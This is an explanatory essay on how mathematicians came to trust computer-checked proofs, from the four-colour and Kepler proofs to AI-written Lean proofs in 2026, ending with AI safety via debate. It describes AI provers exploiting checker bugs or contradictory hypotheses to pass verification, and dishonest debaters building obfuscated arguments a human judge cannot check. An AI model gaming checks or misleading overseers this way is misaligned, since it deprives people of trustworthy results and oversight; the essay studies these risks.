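Appel and Haken replaced the five-sided region with larger clusters of regions, called *configurations*. A configuration is *reducible* if, for any map that contains it, a four-colouring of some smaller map always leads to a four-colouring of the whole map, as in steps 2 and 3. A smallest counterexample therefore can't contain a reducible configuration. Appel and Haken listed more than 1,400 configurations and argued by hand, in about 10,000 cases, that any smallest counterexample must contain one of them. They then used a computer to confirm that every configuration on the list is reducible, which took roughly a billion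 cases.

In 1995 Robin Thomas and three colleagues produced a simpler proof of the same kind, with 633 configurations. For 137 of these, the surrounding ring has 14 regions, so each has about 20 million cases to check. A person checking one case a second, day and night, would need about 87 years for those 137 alone.

The plan is easy to survey, though, and a reader who has followed it can say what would happen in a different case, such as a map on the surface of a doughnut. There, corners minus borders plus regions equals 0 instead of 2, so the average region has exactly six sides. Step 1 no longer guarantees a region with five or fewer, and the argument can't start. Some maps on a doughnut do need seven colours. But the plan doesn't explain why a complete list of reducible configurations should exist. Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully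 understood".

Gonthier points out that running the program again does little to settle doubts about it, because a programmer's mistake will recur every time. In 2000 he produced a formal proof that part of the 1995 code was correct. He then had to ask whether the *specification*, the formal statement of what he had proved about the code, was right. He solved this by formalising the whole theorem, so that people only had to judge a statement about maps and colours. He finished in 2005 using Coq, a *proof assistant* (software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language). Gonthier proved once that whenever his checking program returns "true", the configuration is reducible, and Coq then ran the program on each configuration, so the formal proof doesn't spell out the 20 million cases.

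### Is the theorem an empirical discovery?

In 1979, long before Gonthier's work, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem meant changing the idea of a proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Mathematical Practice*, he thought that people had expected proofs to be convincing, surveyable and formalisable. He granted that Appel and Haken's proof was convincing and in principle formalisable, but denied that anyone could survey it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

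1. To know the theorem from this proof, people must know that every configuration on the list is reducible.
2. Nobody can establish that by reading, so they rely on the computer's output.
3. The output is good evidence only if the program is correct and the machine ran it properly, and people learn such things from experience.
4. So their knowledge of the theorem is partly empirical.

Philosophers had usually taken mathematics to be *a priori*, meaning its justification doesn't depend on experience. Tymoczko imagined a Martian genius called Simon, whose colleagues come to accept theorems because "Simon says". He thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better grounds for relying on computers.

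Ludwig Wittgenstein had already made surveyability central to proof, in a slightly different sense. Enayat (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that for Wittgenstein a proof need not be short or easy, but people must be able to reproduce it and recognise the result as the same proof. A sum written out in thousands of tally marks fails this test, because nobody can tell by looking whether a copy has lost a mark. The text of Appel and Haken's program might pass, but a printout of its billion cases would not.

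Paul Teller replied to Tymoczko in 1980 that surveying is how people find out that something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, a computer gives people a new way to survey proofs, much as pencil and paper let them check sums they couldn't do in their heads. This is a good answer to the claim that the concept of proof has changed, but it doesn't affect step 3, because people still need evidence that the new method works.

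Tyler Burge objected to the move from step 3 to step 4. Someone on page 40 of a long proof relies on memory for the result on page 3. Their memory has to work, but "my memory is reliable" is not a premise of the proof, and the reader's knowledge can still be a priori. Burge thought the same can be true of accepting other people's word, because a person is entitled to believe an intelligible message presented as true unless there is reason to doubt it. In a 1998 paper he extended this idea to computers. On this view, someone could know the four-colour theorem a priori from a printout, even though that knowledge depends on working circuits and eyesight.

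The exception for doubt matters here because mathematicians in 1976 knew that programs often contain mistakes, and only evidence about this particular program could answer that worry. Even the formal proof doesn't remove the need for such evidence. Gonthier says people can establish "empirically" that the proof checker is valid, by running it on many inputs. Tymoczko seems to be right about the need for evidence, but his conclusion is less specific to computers than it looks, because human readers miss mistakes too, as they did with Kempe's proof. Hamami (2020), in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, discusses the stronger "reliability argument" that, since mathematicians are fallible, proof as they practise it might be no more reliable than some methods that aren't proofs.

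### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which people stack cannonballs. That arrangement fills π/√18, or about 74 per cent, of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. Hales (2024) recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that a panel of twelve referees worked on it for years, until they were exhausted and quit.

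*A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) quotes Jeffrey Lagarias's account of the review at the *Annals of Mathematics*. The referees checked many specific assertions in detail and found them essentially correct in every case, which gave them "a strong degree of conviction of the essential correctness of this proof approach". But they could not reliably check every step, and the full proof was published only in 2006, without complete certification. The journal adopted a policy for computer-assisted proofs under which referees might not check the computer part line by line, but would examine how the authors had guarded against error.

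By then Hales had launched a project called Flyspeck to produce a formal proof and, in his words, "bypass the referees". The proof has the same broad shape as that of the four-colour theorem, since it reduces the possible counterexamples to a finite list and eliminates them. It has four parts, and most of the checking used a proof assistant called HOL Light:

- A text of about 300 pages reduces the problem from infinitely many balls to one ball and its close neighbours, whose arrangement a graph describes. The computer checked the main argument in about five hours.
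- One program lists every graph that could come from a counterexample. The search went through about two billion graphs and ended with 18,762.
- Another program rules these graphs out by showing that certain systems of linear inequalities have no solution. There were 43,078 systems, which took about 15 hours.
- A third program proves nearly a thousand more complicated inequalities about distances and angles. Flyspeck split them into more than 23,000 pieces, and checking them took about 5,000 processor-hours.

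The project finished in 2014, after an estimated 20 person-years of work, and its proof scripts run to about half a million lines. (Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that an AI system produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in 2026.) HOL Light's *kernel*, the part that ultimately accepts or rejects each step, is only a few hundred lines long, and other people have examined it closely.

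Flyspeck verified a different proof from the one the referees had read. Hales had rewritten the proof using a way of dividing space that Christian Marchal introduced in 2007, and Hales and colleagues say they cannot vouch for the original proof or its code. They corrected hundreds of small errors. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) had already addressed the most significant one, which was in the original's hardest section. They also found a bug in the program that lists the graphs. It had done no harm in 1998, but it caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs.

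People still had to judge whether the formal statement expressed Kepler's claim. The statement is that, for every packing of balls of radius 1, there is a number c such that, for every r of at least 1, a sphere of radius r contains at most πr³/√18 + cr² of the balls' centres. Each ball has 1/r³ of the sphere's volume, so dividing by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r, and c/r shrinks towards zero as the sphere grows. A reader can check in a few minutes that the statement matches Kepler's claim, even though no one can survey the proof.

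### Thurston on what mathematicians want

Neither computer check shows why the theorem holds. In 1994 the geometer William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that the controversy over Appel and Haken's work had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof, and reflected a desire for "human understanding of a proof". He wrote that "what we are producing is human understanding", and he did not measure success by the proving of theorems.

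Thurston's best evidence comes from his own career. As a young man he proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in a style few outsiders could follow. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field. He believed plenty of good questions remained, but newcomers found the key proofs too hard to learn. When he moved to three-dimensional spaces, he put far more effort into explaining how he thought and sent regular notes to about 1,200 people.

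Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had provoked the essay, warned in their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that someone of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Thurston's reading of the four-colour controversy is also only partly right, since some critics did worry about programming errors. It fits the Kepler conjecture even less well, because the referees were troubled by their lack of certainty, and Hales responded with a formal proof, which offered certainty to people who might never understand the argument.

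### Does understanding make proofs reliable?

*Reliability of mathematical inference* (Avigad 2020) connects verification and understanding, which have so far looked like separate goods, in the case of ordinary proofs. It starts from what Avigad calls the standard view, that an informal proof is correct only if a corresponding formal proof exists. If a reader has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging each step, the chance of judging every step correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, for a proof of 100 steps, and less than 2 per cent for 400. Formal proofs of even simple results can need thousands of steps. If readers only checked proofs step by step, we would expect mathematics to be full of false theorems.

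Avigad's explanation is that readers use the structure of a proof. They compare it with proofs they know and concentrate on the differences. They also test general claims against examples. Someone who reads that (ab)ⁿ = aⁿbⁿ in a proof about groups will quickly think of a group where the order of multiplication matters, and object. Readers also look for more than one route to a result. If three independent routes each have a 25 per cent chance of failing, all three fail less than 2 per cent of the time. These habits draw on the abilities that Avigad elsewhere counts as understanding.

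The Kepler proof gives this account some support. It contained hundreds of errors, any one of which would have invalidated a formal proof, yet people who knew what each part was for could repair them. The referees' broad conviction, based on the approach and a sample of the details, also turned out to be justified.

Kempe's proof is a harder case, because it had a clear plan and short, separate cases and still misled its readers for a decade. Avigad could reply that the structure limited the damage, since later mathematicians kept Kempe's method and applied it to configurations where it works. That is true, but the repair took almost a century. In Thurston's own example, experts quickly came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. They were right about the approach, but detailed checking then exposed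 a serious gap, which Wiles took about a year to close with Richard Taylor's help.

Some of the strategies don't need understanding. Hales and Ferguson each wrote their own code for the inequalities and compared the results, a form of redundancy that requires no insight into why the inequalities hold. Human readers may also be less independent than the 25 per cent calculation assumes, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things. Many readers don't check, and Corfield (2008), in *Reliability*, quotes the mathematician Melvyn Nathanson's complaint that for long and difficult proofs people "rely on the judgments of the bosses in the field".

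Avigad gives examples but no error rates, so the size of the effect is unknown. The most plausible version of the claim is that understanding helps people find and fix errors, and that without it they couldn't reliably check long proofs by reading alone. This doesn't imply that a proof people understand is correct, or that verification requires understanding once a proof assistant is available.

### Where deference came in

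Mathematicians accepted both theorems by the standard of verification, although nobody had fully met it in 1976 or 2006. Readers of Appel and Haken's paper could work through the argument by hand, but relied on a computer for the configurations. The *Annals* accepted Hales and Ferguson's calculations on the evidence of the referees' spot checks and the precautions the two had taken. Thurston may well be right that mathematicians wanted understanding from these proofs, but they accepted the theorems without it.

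The formal proofs replaced much of this deference with reliance on small, well-tested checking programs. Most mathematicians have never run those programs, so they also defer to the people who have. Flyspeck also requires deference to the person who translated one of its results by hand. Its list of graphs comes from a different proof assistant, Isabelle, and the translated result is used in HOL Light as an assumption. Hales calls this translation the weakest link in the project. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk and John Harrison made another translation, partly by machine, and Hales notes that someone still needs to check whether it agrees with his.

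## Machine-checked mathematics in 2026: the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's theorems

Gonthier and Hales each started from a proof that people had written and partly read. In 2026, AI systems began to produce formal proofs that nobody had read. The most famous of these proves the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that Bernhard Riemann made in 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI system, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. The release consisted of a four-page note and about 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, with no paper.

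The next day the communities that develop Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, declared their "full confidence" that the proof is correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two days later Maier wrote in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from end to end.

### The hypothesis and the plan of its proof

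Riemann studied the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …. The sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part ½. Alpöge and Claude also proved the corresponding claim for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

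The zeros matter because they determine how far the primes stray from their expected distribution. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) maps the argument in 14 components. Much simplified, it goes like this:

1. Take a certain weighted count of the primes and their powers up to x, and subtract its expected size. Apart from a constant and some tiny terms, the remainder is a sum of waves, one for each zero. A zero with real part β produces a wave whose height grows like x to the power β.
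2. Show that over long stretches of large x, the remainder never rises much above √x.
3. A zero with real part 0.6 would sooner or later push the remainder above that ceiling. The same goes for any real part greater than ½, so there are no such zeros.
4. Apart from −2, −4 and so on, the zeros come in mirror pairs on either side of the line with real part ½. A zero to the left of the line would have a partner to the right, so all of them lie on it.

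A reader who follows this can already tell how some changes would affect the argument. If step 2 gave only a ceiling of x to the power 0.6, for instance, the argument would not rule out zeros with real parts between 0.4 and 0.6. But nearly all the difficulty is in step 2. The proof gets its ceiling by using chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another, and a great deal of other modern number theory. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of the chain and admits to not having mastered large parts of the argument.

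Alpöge's note gave the length of an unpublished prose version as more than 250,000 pages. Three days later, he said the number was a joke and his code was full of rubbish (Imperatrice, 2026, *« C’était une blague »*). *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which would take more than three years to read at 50 pages a day.

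### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write statements and proofs. They can find a proof by any method, including trial and error. Lean expands the proof into elementary steps, and its kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules.

For example, a proof might apply the lemma "every multiple of 4 is even" to the number 12. The kernel substitutes 12 into the lemma and checks that the next piece of the proof proves that 12 is a multiple of 4. If that piece only proves that 12 is a multiple of 3, the kernel rejects the step, even though the conclusion that 12 is even is true.

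Every proof rests on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and users can add others. They can also write "sorry" in place of a proof, and the file will still compile despite the gap. In a discussion among Lean users about AI-written proofs, Rute (2025) warned that each added axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". Alpöge's theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, and volunteers who searched the code found no gaps.

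Most Lean proofs draw on Mathlib, a library that people have built and reviewed over several years. Hales counts nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions in it.

Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. They appeared on the Xena blog, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

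1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? (This is a question of fit.)
2. Does the code compile? (Verification.)
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated? (Verification, though the answer to question 1 is of little use without it.)
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? (This asks whether the verification itself is reliable.)

None of the questions is about understanding.

### Matching the statement to the theorem

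Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem. Someone might write in Lean that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and when a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, both sides are 0. Ruling out the case where all three are 0 would not fix it, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The statement has to require that a and b are both positive.

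Lean will compile that faulty statement, but it will not compile any proof of it. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If the author had accidentally added the condition that n is less than 3, no number would meet both conditions, and the statement would be true because it covered no cases. Lean would then accept a proof of a line or two. Rute mentions such contradictory assumptions as one simple way an AI system can make a proof look better than it is.

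For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities could point to a definition already in Mathlib that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The definition excludes 1 because a Lean function must have a value everywhere, even at the one point where ζ is undefined.

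Readers who are unsure about Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can also check the result less directly, by inspecting a much more elementary statement. Maier reports that the proof, combined with an existing formalisation, yields Robin's inequality, which does not involve the zeta function. Mathematicians have known since the 1980s that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Under it, the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). For n = 10,080, they add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,877.

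### When the proof is evidence for the statement

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the classification says that each one belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. In 2026 the AI company Axiom announced a formal proof. The file that states the theorem imports more than 250,000 lines of an AI-written library, about 5,600 of which contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

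Buzzard nevertheless considers the proof by Axiom's system strong evidence that the statement is right. The reasoning seems to be that if a typing error in the definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, had turned it into some other group, the real Monster would be a simple group missing from the list. The statement would then be false and could not have been proved. Since it was proved, errors of that kind are very unlikely.

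This reasoning has limits, because an error that made the list of simple groups too long would leave the statement true. In the worst case, one badly written entry might cover every simple group and make the theorem trivial. A suspiciously short proof would reveal that mistake, but one extra group could easily go unnoticed.

The argument also relies on mathematicians already believing the classification. They expect the correct statement to be true and most garbled versions to be false, so a proof is evidence that the statement was written down correctly. A proof is much weaker evidence of this when nobody knows the answer to the question beforehand. The proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib. Until someone proves or refutes it, people can test those definitions only by reading them or working out examples.

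### Compiling and comparing

Compiling the code means running all of it through Lean, which takes unusual equipment when the proof is very large. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine quickly ran out of memory. He declined to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also used a sandbox, an isolated part of a computer, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. Dozens of people reported that the code for the Riemann proof compiled, and they all obtained the same exported proof file.

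The third question is needed because a large archive could contain its own altered definition of something like "RiemannHypothesis". The kernel would then correctly verify a theorem nobody had vetted. A program called Comparator guards against this. According to Lean's documentation, a person writes the theorem's statement in a "challenge" file, leaves a gap for the proof, and lists the axioms a proof may use. Comparator then checks whether the theorem in a separate "solution" file has the same statement.

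The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a challenge file that imports only Mathlib, and two independent tools found that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Without this step, the experts might have vetted the definition in one statement while the machines checked a proof of another.

### Bugs in the checker

Lean's kernel has had at least one serious bug. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof had no visible gaps, but it exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain complicated definitions. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) recounts that Kiran Gopinathan reduced it three days later to a short proof of a plain contradiction,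 and that Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour.

Such a bug threatens every theorem because anything follows from a contradiction. With the faulty kernel, one could have proved both the Riemann hypothesis and its negation. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another bug, which let Lean display a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as checked and was present in all stable versions up to 4.33.1.

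Bugs like these matter more when AI systems write the proofs. A system rewarded for getting proofs past the checker may learn to use any trick that works, and nobody will notice the trick by reading 17 million lines. Maier adds that some of Alpöge's code bypasses Lean's usual preliminary checks, leaving the kernel as the only safeguard.

The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore ran the exported proof through Lean's own kernel and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Because the export is a plain record of the proof, using it also protects against malicious code in the original files. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided that set theory is consistent. This addresses the risk of a flaw in Lean's logic itself, which would affect every checker that followed the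 logic correctly, however many were used.

A sceptic could still ask what software had checked the proof about con-leche. But for the result on the Riemann hypothesis to be wrong, several separately written programs would all have to make a mistake on the same proof. Their agreement is much better evidence than the referees of the Kepler conjecture had. A few of the slowest runs had not finished when the communities announced their full confidence, but none of the later results that Maier or Rubinstein describes contradicted the announcement.

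### OpenAI's theorems

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, around 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Three papers without code have since been withdrawn over a sign error. The papers with code are not necessarily reliable either. Buzzard found that, of the 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, a different and lesser result, though Buzzard calls it impressive. The code may be valid, but it does not verify the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it did, and said only that the code went with the papers, but readers had to compare the theorem in the code with the one in the paper to notice the difference.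 Buzzard stresses that nobody had yet run all four tests on many of the remaining papers, though he saw no particular reason to expect failures.

A Lean proof and a written proof can differ even when they state the same theorem. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the two proofs do not correspond for the fluid-flow result OpenAI announced in September. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but Lean has not checked the written argument that a reader would study, so that argument could contain a mistake. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, say that many of the Lean and written proofs in the October release diverge in this way, and that most of the written versions are impenetrable.

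Torres points out that the Riemann proof did not have this problem at first, because there was no written version of it. The problem arose as soon as people began to write versions.

### How much of the Riemann proof people can now follow

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a new Lean proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original, and a second edition, meant for reading, has about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted the compact edition after a five-hour run. This supports Alpöge's prediction that the argument would become much simpler, at least as measured by the length of the code.

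Shortening a formal proof does not by itself give number theorists an account they can learn from. Rubinstein has also written a 265-page working guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, the kind of bound that step 2 requires. It then reduces that bound to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves a crucial arithmetic bound unproved.

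Both accounts make it easier to follow how the bound leads to the theorem, but neither gives a full proof of the bound. In terms of Hamami and Morris's tree, readers have the top branches but cannot yet reconstruct the part that contains most of the argument.

A Google employee posted a 43-page text, written with Google's AI system Gemini, that sets out the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Lausson (2026) notes in *De 17 millions de lignes de code à 43 pages* that no mathematician had reviewed it by 30 November. It may turn out to be a good account, but the six kernels checked Lean code, and their verdict doesn't extend to a prose text written with another AI system.

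Prose proofs by human authors need checking too. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI and meant to prove the same hypothesis. According to Torres, the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the proof.

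Understanding can also come much faster. In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The goal is to decide whether any choice of true and false meets every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n letters there are 2ⁿ choices to try. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis was that the work must still grow exponentially with n. OpenAI's refutation came with a Lean proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

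One possible reason for the difference is that refuting the hypothesis takes only one faster method and a proof that it works. People can follow what the method does on a small example, but the hard part of the Riemann proof has nothing as easy to try out.

### The dispute over understanding

In September 2026, before either result, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Thurston had said much the same about the four-colour theorem. By 2026, however, companies could produce solutions far faster than anyone could absorb them.

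The Riemann proof bears out part of this. It solved the problem without giving mathematicians an understanding of the solution. Buzzard said afterwards that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). It is less clear that the proof has done harm. That depends on whether mathematicians study it or lose interest because the problem is no longer open, and two weeks is too short to tell.

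Avigad and colleagues, leading formalisers who favour the use of AI, complain more specifically that a formal proof is worth little if nobody uses it. After the company Math, Inc. produced a formal proof of a theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions, the team already working on one found it easier to throw the company's code away than to clean it up. Avigad and colleagues also expect little lasting value from Anthropic's code for Fermat's Last Theorem, since Andrew Wiles's theorem was not seriously in doubt. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* correctly presents the result as the first complete computer-checked proof, but mathematicians had understood Wiles's argument for decades.

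This complaint is strongest for theorems that people already knew. For an open problem, knowing that a statement is true can be very useful by itself. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisations. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime and showed that it always gives the right answer if the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions holds. That guarantee no longer depends on an assumption, and understanding the proof would not make it stronger. Avigad and colleagues allow for something like this when they write that correctness played a key role in the fluid-flow result.

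In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage is hopeful, telling students that understanding is the goal and that mathematics is not a race. Persiflage looks forward to learning about the proof as mathematicians "collectively come to understand it". In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao, one of the Fields medallists, urged mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". On this view, Alpöge and Claude have found a proof, but it still has to be digested.

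There is some precedent for reaching understanding through a formal proof. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own important proofs, and Johan Commelin led a team that checked it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, and Scholze called Lean "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is". A formal proof can help because a reader can remove a lemma and see at once which later steps depend on it, though this doesn't show why anyone would have thought of the lemma.

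Commelin's team also started from a proof that a mathematician had devised and could discuss with them. The original Riemann code has no comments, and its human author is still learning the argument. Readers can ask Claude why a step is there, but Lean cannot check whether the answer is right.

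## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

Most questions that people put to AI systems have no formal version that Lean could check, so a person has to judge the answer, often knowing less than the system that gave it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed to help that person by having a second AI system debate the answer with the first. Each system is trained to win, and the human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information.

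"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The judge only has to decide whether express passports take two weeks, rather than compare beaches, prices and weather. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Alaska was not the best answer.

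Irving and colleagues propose debate as a training method in which each verdict serves as a reward. After training, the system can answer questions without debating them. Both systems may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. The method depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard whether this holds in a particular setting as a question for experiment.

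### One path through 1,024 leaves

A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about how many primes there are below some limit. To see what the judge learns, suppose that in a small version of this debate Alice says there are 173 primes from 1 to 1,024. The correct number is 172.

1. Alice has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and answers 97 from 1 to 512 and 76 from 513 to 1,024. The judge checks that 97 + 76 = 173.
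2. Bob points to the half with the false count, which is the second. Alice splits it again, into 38 from 513 to 768 and 38 from 769 to 1,024. The judge checks the sum, and Bob points to the second half again.
3. After ten splits, one number is left, and Alice's earlier answers require it to be prime. The number is 1,001. The judge divides it by 7, gets exactly 143, and declares Bob the winner.

The whole argument is a tree with 1,024 leaves, one for each number. The judge has followed one ten-step path through it, doing ten additions and one division.

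The judge has *verified* that Alice's sums add up and that 1,001 is not prime, so Alice has said something false. That alone doesn't prove that 173 is wrong, because a second mistake elsewhere could cancel the first, nor does it prove that the right answer is 172.

Suppose Alice says 172 and gives the correct count at every split. Bob has to challenge something, so the debate ends at, say, 997, which is prime. The judge has again checked only one leaf and *infers* that the other 1,023 are correct, because Bob is trained to win and would have steered towards any false count. This inference is about the players, and it works only if Bob can find false counts and has learned to steer towards them. It is close to Hardwig's deference, except that the judge relies on a rivalry between two experts instead of the honesty of one.

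The debate has not helped the judge *understand* why there are 172 primes, so the judge will need another debate to find out how many there are up to 2,048.

Irving and colleagues claim only that "a single path chosen by strong agents provides evidence for the whole tree". They also discuss a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debate might come down to whether "the free functor is unique" follows from three other statements about functors. Someone who doesn't know what a functor is could still see that it follows. But they expect this to make readers uneasy, and they ask, "Are humans good at checking logical statements containing words they do not understand?"

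In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman presented debate as a way to get to where "the human fully understood why that answer is correct", without deferring much to the model. The holiday debate might achieve that, because the passport is the actual reason for the choice. A debate that goes ten levels deep usually won't give the judge that understanding, even if the judge gets every verdict right.

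### What the theory promises

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with a computer program that can do only quick checks. The problems it can help to solve then depend on how many moves the debaters get:

- With no debaters, the program must find the answer itself. It can multiply two numbers, for example. (This class is called P.)
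- With one system proposing an answer, the program only has to check it. To show that three colours are enough for a particular map, a system can produce a colouring, and the program checks each border. (NP)
- With a second system objecting, the program can handle claims such as "no destination is better than this one", because the second system will name a better one if it exists.
- With as many moves as the problem needs, the program can judge who would win a game of Go that has a limit on its number of turns. The debaters play the game, and the program counts the score. (PSPACE)

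PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. According to the theorem, debate with perfect play gives the right answer to all of them. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy, since it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake on a quick check. Trials with people soon exposed a problem with assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power.

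### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported on trials in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard for anyone to locate, which they called the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is, and can rely on so many plausible subclaims, each of which could easily be false, that some of them probably are.

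Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test, based on Gary Miller's, shows that this number has factors but doesn't find them. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that it has no factors, because there are none below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding out where a factor lies. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because running the test is so obviously easier than finding the factors. In their physics debates, they saw no such way to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

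An argument might have 1,000 steps and one flaw that neither debater can locate. The honest debater can only pick a step at random, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the flaw. Usually, the judge will see a sound step and a debater who insists that the mistake is somewhere else. The judge would see the same thing if the argument were sound and the objector were lying. Reaching a 90 per cent chance of finding the flaw means checking 900 different steps, so the debate saves the judge very little work.

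In the debate about primes, the judge relied on Bob wanting to win and being able to find the false count. Here, the honest debater wants to win just as much but can't find the flaw, so the judge can't rely on that incentive to expose it.

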